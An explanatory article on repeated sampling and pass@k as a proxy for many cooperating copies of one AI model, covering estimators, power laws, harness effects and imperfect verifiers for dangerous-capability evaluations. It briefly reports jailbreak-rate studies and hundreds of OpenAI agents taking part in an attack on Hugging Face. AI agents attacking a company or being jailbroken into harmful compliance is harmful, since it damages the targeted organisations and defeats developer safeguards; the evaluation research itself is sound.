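# Repeated sampling as a stand-in for many copies of one AI model working together

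## Why evaluators sample one model many times instead of running many copies together

Repeated sampling means giving an AI model the same task many times, each time from a fresh start, and recording how often it succeeds. Evaluators, the people at AI companies, government institutes and universities who measure what models can do, use it to find out how reliable a model is. They also use it as a stand-in for testing what many copies of the model could do if they all worked at once, which is harder to test. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, can easily start as many copies as their hardware can run.

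Suppose an evaluator can run 100 such processes and wants to know whether a model can prove a hard theorem. The evaluator could run all 100 separately and check whether any of them produced a proof, or have them work as one team with a shared forum. Evaluators mostly choose separate runs, even when they want to know what a team could do. This choice is sensible given the cost, but the results carry over to teams in only one direction: a proof from a separate run indicates that a team could find one too, while a failure of all 100 runs doesn't show that a team would fail.

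### Attempts, populations and teams

An *instance*, or copy, is one running process of a model, with its own tools and its own context (the text available to it). All instances of a model have the same weights, but their runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and an early difference can change the rest of the run. An *attempt*, or sample, is one complete run at a task by one instance without access to the other runs. The *verifier* is whatever judges the attempt: a test suite, a proof checker, a scoring program, another model or a person.

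*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@k*, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Over a set of tasks, it is the expected share solved at least once in k attempts. Evaluators estimate it from a pool of recorded attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states that these attempts must be independent and all come from the same unchanging system for the estimate to be right on average. When the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or a fail, the corresponding method is *best-of-n*, which draws n independent attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one.

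Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repair security flaws in software, has 250 tasks and allows four attempts at each. Its four leading agents score within three points of one another on pass@1 but range from 72.8% to 79.2% on pass@4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks and on some but not all attempts at 44 more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, with 132 tasks solved on every attempt and 66 on only some, so it gained more from retries. It solved 198 tasks at least once, compared with 182 for GPT-6 Astra.

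A *population* is all the instances of one model working on a task, whether or not they communicate. A *team* is a group of instances in which at least some read what others have written, so a hundred isolated runs are a population but not a team.

The difference between sampling one model repeatedly and running many copies together matters most for what safety researchers call an *inability argument*, which uses test results to argue that a model cannot do a specific dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network. An attacker with enough hardware can run many copies and organise them in any way that works. If the evidence consists of 100 failed separate attempts, evaluators have to explain what those failures imply about 100 copies that communicate with each other.

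### Why sampling is cheap

Repeated sampling needs no machinery beyond what a single attempt needs, because the evaluator just starts the same program again. For copies to work as a team, somebody has to build a way for them to exchange findings without getting in each other's way. For the experiments in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the design minimal, but they still built a message log that every instance could add to and none could erase, a board for measured results, numbered slots that instances raced to claim so that no two took the same approach, and file locks so that two instances could not overwrite a shared answer at once. They also wrote a prompt explaining when to adopt another instance's idea. Each of these choices can affect the result, so a disappointing score could be due to either the model or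 the design.

The larger saving comes from reusing one pool of attempts to get results for many budgets. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of 29 game tasks. It solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three, so one batch of runs gave pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3.

The same method works for scores, by averaging the best score over subsets of runs. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best of one run is the average of all five scores, 5.4. The expected best of two is the average of the higher score in each of the ten possible pairs, 7.1. The best of all five is 9. In the same way, a pool of 100 runs gives the expected best score for every number of runs from 1 to 100.

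The results of ten members of a team of 100 can't show how a team of ten would do, because what each member did depended on what the other 99 had posted. The evaluator therefore has one observation, of one team size. Learning as much about teams of 100 as 100 independent attempts reveal about single attempts would take 100 teams, or 10,000 instances. Wang and colleagues let each instance work for 12 hours, so this would take 120,000 agent-hours, compared with 1,200 for the independent attempts. They made about 100 independent runs on each of 12 tasks, but they ran teams larger than ten on only four of those tasks, one to five times for each size.

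Sampling's advantage shrinks as the number of attempts being estimated approaches the number of runs in the pool. A pool of 100 runs contains only one set of 100, so its "best of 100" figure is a single observation. A reliable estimate for k attempts needs many more than k runs. Still, the same pool also provides an estimate for every smaller number of attempts, with no further runs.

Running large teams of agents is expensive even for the richest developers. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents, but the company never tested whether 1,000 would have done nearly as well. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that running thousands of agents was too expensive to try the comparison, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in October 2026.

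### A lower bound, an estimate or an upper bound

Suppose a model gets 100 attempts at each task in a set and solves 40% of the tasks at least once. An evaluator might take this to mean that a population of 100 instances would solve at least 40% of the tasks if suitably organised (a lower bound), about 40% (an estimate), or no more than 40% (an upper bound). An inability argument requires the upper bound.

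Some populations consist of instances that ignore each other, and for those, given a reliable verifier, pass@k describes how often the group succeeds. Some well-known products worked this way in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro ran several instances in parallel on the same task, without much coordination. If the instances communicate, pass@k remains a good estimate only if the gains from communicating happen to cancel the losses, and the sampling data can't show whether they do.

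### Why the lower bound holds

Repeated sampling gives a lower bound on how well many copies can do together. One way to organise 100 instances, even if they can communicate, is to have each work alone and use the verifier to pick out a success at the end, which is exactly what repeated sampling measures. The best way of organising them must do at least as well, provided that the model, tools, budget and verifier are the same.

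Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) makes this point more generally in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups of agents with single agents at equal cost. A non-communicating system consists of separate threads, which are series of model calls. Each call reads only the task and earlier output from its own thread, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote produces the final answer. In a communicating system, at least one call can also read from another thread, but it can ignore what it reads. The best communicating system therefore does at least as well as the best non-communicating one.

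Making many short attempts is only one way to use a model without communication between instances. A single very long attempt, or a mix of long and short ones, might do better on the same budget. Pass@k can therefore be some way below the best that isolated instances could achieve, which can itself be below the best that a team could achieve.

The provisos matter, especially the one about the verifier. An evaluator usually has an answer key or a hidden test, but a population of copies working on a real problem may have neither, so it could produce a correct answer without being able to identify it. Pass@k would count that as a success, though the person who needs the answer would not. The task must also allow fresh starts. An evaluator can reset a simulated network after every failed break-in, but a real network's owners may notice the first failure and block further attempts.

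It is also hard to give teams and independent instances equal budgets, because communicating uses computation. Park and colleagues gave every instance the same allowance whether or not it belonged to a team, but their teams of five still produced nearly twice as much text as five independent instances. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for such cases, showing that communication helped requires comparing the team with isolated instances that used at least as much of the resource in question, while showing that it did not help requires isolated instances that used no more than the team.

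### Why a particular team can still do worse

The lower bound applies to the best-organised team, and evaluators don't know in advance how to organise one. On two of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran a single team of 100, the team scored below the best of 100 independent instances. They also tried teams of ten in which one instance, an *orchestrator*, assigned the work and collected the reports. On three tasks these teams did worse than independent instances at every budget, because workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share findings only through it.

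The evidence on teams of 100 is weak because there were so few of them. The result may also be partly due to the forum, whose index showed members of the largest teams only the newest posts and those they had not read. But a clumsy forum is the kind of problem that makes real teams perform below their potential, so this caveat does little to support the idea that any team will match sampling.

Smaller teams can fall short as well. Park and colleagues found that pairs of communicating instances did no better than two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Feedback during these tasks may not reliably show which partial solution is better. An evaluator who builds one team that scores below pass@k can't conclude that teamwork adds nothing, because the model might do much better with a different team design.

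### Why there is no upper bound

Pass@k is generous because it counts a problem as solved even if only one attempt in 100 succeeds, and because it assumes that someone will recognise that success. But it is not necessarily a ceiling on what a team of copies could do, because each attempt has to reach the solution by itself. If one attempt finds the first half of an answer and another finds the second half, both count as failures, even though a team whose members could read each other's notes might have finished.

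Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model well short of the current best, on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules by playing. The model played one of the games 64 times alone and never completed it. Teams of five instances of the model completed the same game in 13 of 20 trials.

Sixty-four solo failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at that rate, five independent attempts would have only about a 21% chance of including a success, far short of what the teams achieved. The teams' extra text cannot explain the gap either, because doubling the attempts to ten would still give a chance of under 40%.

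This was the most dramatic of 25 games. Teams of five completed only four of them, and most of the rest were too hard for the model either way, so the experiment is poor evidence about how often teams surpass sampling. But one clear exception is enough to show that sampling isn't an upper bound on what teams can do. The practical implication, which Wang and colleagues raise when discussing a browser-hacking task in their own study, is that tests of single agents may understate what groups of them can do.

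### What changed in 2026

For a long time, evaluators could easily ignore the difference between sampling and teamwork because models were bad at teamwork. Developers who wanted instances to cooperate mostly wrote the instructions for cooperating by hand. Epoch AI gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, whose prompts defined separate roles for searching and for checking citations and specified how many instances to start. Epoch AI predicted that such scaffolding would be replaced by models that had learned in training when to start other instances and how to divide the work.

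*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes an early published case of training an orchestrator to create subagents and assign them work. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Most of the reward depended on how well the task turned out, but Moonshot added two bonuses to prevent specific failures. One rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. The other rewarded it for subtasks that the subagents finished, because it could earn the first bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training.

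Moonshot also changed how it counted time. For each stage, it added the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Ten subagents taking 20 steps each thus count as 20 steps, while a single subagent taking 200 counts as 200, so splitting the work helps only if it shortens the longest piece. On broad information searches, the resulting system scored 79.0% on a measure that combines completeness with accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement puts the limit at 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the next version, K2.6, raised those limits to 300 and 4,000, and that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm.

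OpenAI has moved in the same direction but has given less detail. Brown said in September 2026 that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. The results of the new training had already become public in July, when, according to Understanding AI, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without being prompted. In August Anthropic compared its usual method of finding software flaws, in which agents work in parallel, with a group of 45 agents that shared a forum. Park and colleagues note that the forum group found more flaws, though it also used more tokens (the units of text that models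 process) and searched more widely.

Training of this kind can improve how well copies work together in ways that repeated sampling doesn't detect. Moonshot froze its subagents' weights while it trained the orchestrator, so the subagents' pass@1 and pass@k could not change, however much better the orchestrator became at using them.

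## How the chance of at least one success grows with independent attempts

For copies that work alone, pass@k on a single task follows from pass@1 by simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and because the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

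pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. For any small success rate p, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance, and three times as many give 95%.

Almost any model looks capable if it gets enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model which gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. Pass@k is therefore informative only when k is a number of attempts that somebody could realistically run. When a task has few possible answers, guessing inflates pass@k after far fewer attempts. On FiNER, a test of labelling numbers in financial reports, *Elicitation or Expansion?* calculates that eight random guesses would include the right label half the time.

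### Estimating pass@k from a pool of runs

Evaluators don't know p. They have a pool of n runs, of which c succeeded, and the obvious shortcut is to put the measured rate c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this shortcut is biased, and they give an estimator that is right on average:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

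Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures.

Suppose 2 of 10 runs succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@3. The ten runs form 120 different groups of three, and 56 of them contain only failures. The other 64 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 64/120, or 53%. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. It is lower because it in effect puts each run back in the pool after drawing it, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

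Chen and colleagues ran Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing code, 200 times on each of 164 programming problems. They used these runs to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive its variance for k = 1 and k = n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance for the values of k in between. With a pool of 100 runs on one task where p is 1%, the typical error is one percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. The second error is so large because the estimate can only be 0% (if no run succeeded) or 100% (if any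 did). Averaging over 100 tasks like this one reduces the error for pass@100 to about five points.

### Why a set of tasks behaves differently from one task

Suppose a test has two tasks, one that the model solves in 90% of attempts and one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts. Its average p is about 45%, and putting that into the formula gives a coverage of 99.7% for ten attempts per task. The actual coverage is about 50%, because ten attempts almost always solve the easy task but almost never solve the hard one.

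| Attempts per task | Easy task | Hard task | True coverage | Formula applied to the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | about 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 100 | about 100% | 1% | 50.5% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 63% | 81.6% | about 100% |

The correct order is to compute pass@k for each task, then average the results. Averaging the single-attempt success rate p across tasks first overstates coverage whenever the tasks differ in difficulty, because surplus successes on easy tasks then make up for failures on hard ones.

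The best-known measurements of this effect come from Brown and colleagues, who used models now long out of date. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue on every attempt, 27 attempts would have been enough to solve 99% of them, but 44% were still unsolved after 250.

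The gap was even wider for Gemma-2B, a very small model, on competitive programming problems. Its coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, coverage would have reached 86%.

### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage was mostly close to a × k^b, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are both negative. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share of tasks therefore shrinks as a power of k. The exceptions included Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs and the Pythia models on competitive programming, where they solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

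A power law is surprising because, on any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the power law by the spread of difficulty across tasks. After k attempts, the model has very probably solved a task if its p is well above 1/k, and very probably hasn't if its p is well below 1/k. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero.

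If a test's tasks were spread evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. By contrast, on a single task with a p of 50%, the chance that nine attempts all fail is 0.2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large k, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). They also prove the converse under mild conditions. When b is small, many tasks are nearly impossible and the unsolved share falls slowly. With b = 0.3, for instance, halving it takes about ten times as many attempts.

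They checked this on Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to jailbreak several leading models of the time, that is, to get them to comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. Results on each problem and prompt followed the exponential pattern, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average jailbreak rate rose faster than any power law. Repeated attempts had jailbroken it on every prompt, so its results had no tail of nearly impossible cases.

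A benchmark average can rise slowly even when the chance of success on individual tasks rises abruptly. If each attempt at a task has the same small chance of success, the chance of at least one success climbs from 5% to 95% as the number of attempts grows about sixtyfold. A benchmark average that has almost levelled off is therefore weak evidence that more attempts would not succeed at one specific task, such as breaking into a particular system.

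### Scores instead of passes and fails

For tasks with a score, such as the speed of a program, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the expected best of N attempts that avoids listing every group of N runs. Sort the L scores in the pool from the lowest, v_1, to the highest, v_L. The run in position i is the best of its group only if the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it, which is true of C(i − 1, N − 1) groups. The estimate is therefore

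the sum of v_i × C(i − 1, N − 1) for i from N to L, divided by C(L, N)

In the earlier example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the best score is 4 in one pair, 5 in two, 7 in three and 9 in four. The average over the ten pairs is (4 + 10 + 21 + 36) / 10 = 7.1. For N from 1 to 5, the estimated average best score is 5.4, 7.1, 8.0, 8.6 and 9, so each extra run adds less than the one before. If scores can only be 0 or 1, this estimator is the same as the one for pass@k.

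Wang and colleagues' experiments showed equally clear diminishing returns. On their 12 tasks, 20 independent instances achieved 60–94% of the improvement from about 100 instances, and 50 instances achieved 81–100%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the improvement over a single attempt grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts.

### What goes wrong when small pools stand in for large numbers of attempts

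A pool of n runs gives a direct estimate of pass@k only up to k = n. For larger k, the evaluator has to assume something about the tasks that no run has solved. For example, 100 runs at the earlier task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts have a 99% chance of containing no success, so the evaluator can hardly distinguish it from an impossible task. Yet with 10,000 attempts per task, coverage of the two-task test would be 82% if the model can solve the hard task at that rate and 50% if the task is impossible.

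An evaluator can't determine pass@2 by adding more tasks if each task is run only once. Suppose half the runs succeed in a very large set of tasks. If every task has a p of 50%, pass@2 is 75%. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, pass@2 is 50%. One run per task can't distinguish these cases, even with a million more tasks, but a second run of each task would.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that when k is larger than the number of runs per task, n, a range of values for pass@k remains possible except in special cases, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The share of tasks left unsolved after k attempts, 1 − pass@k, is the average of (1 − p)^k over the tasks, where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. This depends on the averages of p, p^2 and so on up to p^k, but counting successes in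 n runs per task determines those averages only up to p^n.

Singh and Singh calculated how wide that range would be for an evaluator with only 16 runs per task, but an unlimited number of similar tasks, who wants to estimate the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They used the records of 10,000 runs per task that Brown and colleagues had published for two Llama 3 models. The highest possible value was 1.5 times the lowest in the most favourable of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the least favourable. With 64 runs per task, the uncertainty shrank to about 3% on the MATH problems and almost disappeared on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A modest increase in runs can therefore narrow the range a great deal, although real evaluators also face noise from having a limited number of tasks.

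The most common way to extrapolate pass@k is to plot it against k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues show that this often works badly and can predict pass rates above 100%. The points all come from the same success counts, so they are not independent, and their noise varies. A power law also tends to hold only for large k, so a line fitted to small values of k can have the wrong slope.

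Their alternative assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most likely, then compute pass@k from the fitted curve. They also give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. Easy tasks need few runs because a model will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts whether its chance on each attempt is 25% or 75%. In tests against records of 10,000 runs per task, this method predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than the older ones.

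The predictions still depend on the beta curve being about right. Singh and Singh found that, on GSM8K, such a forecast could understate the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85. The likely reason is that one of the 127 problems had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 while all the others were above 20%, and a smooth curve fits a single outlier poorly. Kazdan and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test their method on success rates below about one in 10,000, and that AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the study used.

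For graded scores, Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, predict the best of N attempts from only the top slice of the scores, because the best of many attempts depends almost entirely on the upper end of the score distribution. They compute the mean and variance of that slice, then find the normal distribution whose upper end has the same mean and variance, so the rest of the scores can have any shape. The predicted best score is the mean of this normal distribution plus its standard deviation times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

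Li and colleagues prove that if the upper end really is normal, the prediction error grows very slowly with N, roughly in line with the square root of log N divided by the size of the pool. For a given pool, the error in predicting the best of 10,000 is then only about 40% larger than in predicting the best of 100. They use these predictions to allocate computation. They sample a few completions of several partial answers, predict which one has the best prospects, and use the remaining computation on it.

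The assumption that the upper end of the scores follows a normal distribution is plausible for the scores studied, which came from reward models (models trained to grade written answers), but less plausible for many benchmarks. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 cannot follow a normal distribution close to that maximum. A small pool of attempts would also give no sign of a rare breakthrough that scores far above the rest unless the pool happened to include one.

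### The best setup for one attempt may not be the best for many

A model's pass@k also depends on its *harness*, the program that writes its prompts, runs its tools and manages its context. *Elicitation or Expansion?* tested 40 harnesses that a coding agent proposed for Qwen3-8B, a small model. The researchers ran each harness 128 times on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The harness with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128.

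A similar reversal occurred between models on LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges from the facts of a case. The smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 44% on pass@1 with an optimised harness, compared with 28% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B with a basic harness. The larger model was ahead from 11 attempts onwards, and at 64 attempts it led by 60% to 56%. The final gap is only four tasks out of 100, so it is weak evidence that the larger model can solve more tasks given many attempts, but the loss of the smaller model's 16-point lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

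The optimised harness mainly made the smaller model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Within 64 attempts, the model solved 53 LawBench tasks with the basic harness. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those tasks and seven others. The 49 tasks solved with both harnesses accounted for 21 of the 25 points by which its pass@1 improved.

Sometimes changing the harness takes a model from never succeeding at a task to succeeding nearly every time. One HotpotQA question required the model to find a page about the film producer George Litto. The basic harness used its second search to repeat the original question, and it never reached the page in 128 runs. An optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. An evaluator who had seen only the 128 failures might have concluded that the model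 couldn't answer the question, when those runs failed because they all used the same poor search query.

The best settings also change with k. A model's *temperature* controls how random its choice of words is. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A lower temperature makes each attempt more likely to succeed, while a higher one produces more varied attempts, which helps when only one has to work. An estimate of what 100 isolated copies could do should therefore use the harness and temperature that give the best results at 100 attempts.

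### Why copies with the same prompt repeat one another

Independent attempts can still be very similar, because independence only means that no run influences another. If a model strongly favours one approach, most of its runs will try that approach.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases of agents making the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time with instructions to build a game together. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents free to choose any subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to produce images)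 or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents can differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and their context. If all three are the same, only random word choices create variety, and a bad decision by one agent is likely to be made by many. People given the same task, by contrast, bring different memories and training to it. The examples of agents making the same choice are anecdotes, not measurements of how often copies do so, and a shared branch name doesn't prove that the code would have been the same. The agents could also communicate, so they were not a clean test of isolated copies. But they all started together, so copying doesn't easily explain the matching branch names, and communication should have made duplicate projects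 easier to avoid.

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is still exact despite this sameness, as long as each run makes its own random choices, because the runs on a given task are then independent. The sameness affects p. If the favoured approach works, p is high and a few attempts are enough. If it fails, success depends on the rare runs that try something else, and the task joins the tail of nearly impossible ones. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes how pass@k levels off after a small number of attempts when a model has only a few distinct ways of solving a problem. In the extreme case, with no randomness at all, every run would be identical, and 100 attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. *UpSkill* (2026) argues that making attempts less alike matters as much as making each one more accurate.

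Pass@k doesn't measure how varied the attempts are. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) notes that two models can have similar scores even though one keeps writing nearly the same program and the other writes many different ones. The difference could matter once copies share their work, because copies that all have the same idea can learn little from one another.

The simplest remedy is to use different prompts. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time with one prompt and never with another, and the evaluator doesn't know which is which. If the evaluator picks one prompt at random and uses it for 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87% with the first prompt and zero with the second, or 43% overall. Splitting the attempts equally between the prompts raises the chance to 64%. On average, mixing prompts is never worse than picking one at random, though it is worse than always using the best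 one.

Asking for more varied answers can lower their quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a prompt that asks for one answer with a prompt that asks for all the answers the model can think of. The second prompt produced more distinct answers, but their average quality was lower and declined as the list went on. The best model also depended on the prompt.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that fine-tuning models on a varied selection of their own attempts raised coverage on three programming benchmarks. Trying different temperatures did not produce the same gains. But the paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers mostly raises pass@1, with little effect on pass@k for large k.

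Using several models introduces differences that no prompt can supply. Suppose model A solves one task 10% of the time and never solves another, while model B has the opposite strengths. A hundred attempts per task by either model would give a coverage of 50%, but 50 attempts by each would give 99.5%. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, applied this idea in a system that samples one model and switches to another depending on how well the answers agree. On seven datasets it beat majority voting among one model's answers, at a lower cost, even when some of the added models were weaker. This result concerns the final answer rather than coverage, and it comes from a mixture of models, which may be able to do much more than any number of isolated copies of one model.

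## Choosing the right answer among many attempts

*Selected accuracy* is how often the chosen answer is correct, so unlike pass@k, it depends on how well a selector can identify a correct attempt. *LatentSift* (2026), a study of software agents, measures both on the same pool of attempts. Its selector can run a project's existing tests and model-written tests, but has no access to the held-out tests that determine which attempts worked. Selected accuracy can't exceed the share of tasks with at least one working attempt in the pool.

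The gap between the two measures can be large. When Brown and colleagues increased the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tested three ways of choosing one answer without the answer key, and the accuracy of the one that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but someone without the key would have chosen a wrong answer to most of them.

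Newer models leave a smaller gap, partly because they fail less often. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task five times. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and 92.1% of tasks had at least one success. A second model that picked one attempt per task reached 86.5%, gaining 3.4 of the 9 percentage points that perfect selection would have added. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the second model chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and gained 2.1 of 8.3 points.

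### Proof checkers

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, selected accuracy equals pass@k. Proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a proof written in a formal language, come closest. One valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough, because the checker can identify it without human help. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. When it later released 722 manuscripts, about half were still unverified.

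A proof checker needs a formal statement of the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, notes that most open problems call for a general proof, so a program can't settle them by testing a number or an example. A program can check formal proofs for many of these problems, but only if Lean's mathematical library has the necessary definitions or short additions can supply them. A model may also find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it.

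Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how AI systems solved that problem with a Lean proof, although the vague published wording left Paul Erdős's meaning unclear. Lean could confirm that the proof established the formal statement, but not that the statement was what Erdős had in mind.

Where no checker exists, people have to read the attempts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which experts graded 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct", so they read about 15 solutions for each good one.

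### Tests that let some wrong answers through

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and someone keeps drawing attempts until one passes. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- It is correct and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It is wrong and fails, and the search continues.

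Only the first two outcomes end the search, so the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes but not the chance that the accepted answer is correct. With f at 1%, an accepted answer is correct about 92% of the time if p is 10%, about 50% if p is 1%, and about 9% if p is 0.1%. When p is 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct answer and almost always include one that passes, but the first answer to pass is still wrong about half the time.

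The verifier has to be strictest on the tasks the model solves least often. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, the verifier can accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers for an accepted answer to be 90% reliable. Rejecting some correct answers does less harm, since further attempts can produce others.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Each problem came with a few tests, and other researchers later added many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended tests. The models they studied are all old now. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model.

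Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the extended ones. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries would have let those models match GPT-4o's accuracy.

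Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on attempts when attempts are free but accepting a wrong program carries a penalty. A correct program earned one point, accepting a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and finding nothing earned zero. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

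Extra attempts can do harm even when they are free, because easy problems usually get an accepted program early and later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. An accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem but only 37% of the time on a hard one. If a false acceptance does as much harm as a correct program does good, a second attempt is worth making on average and a third is not.

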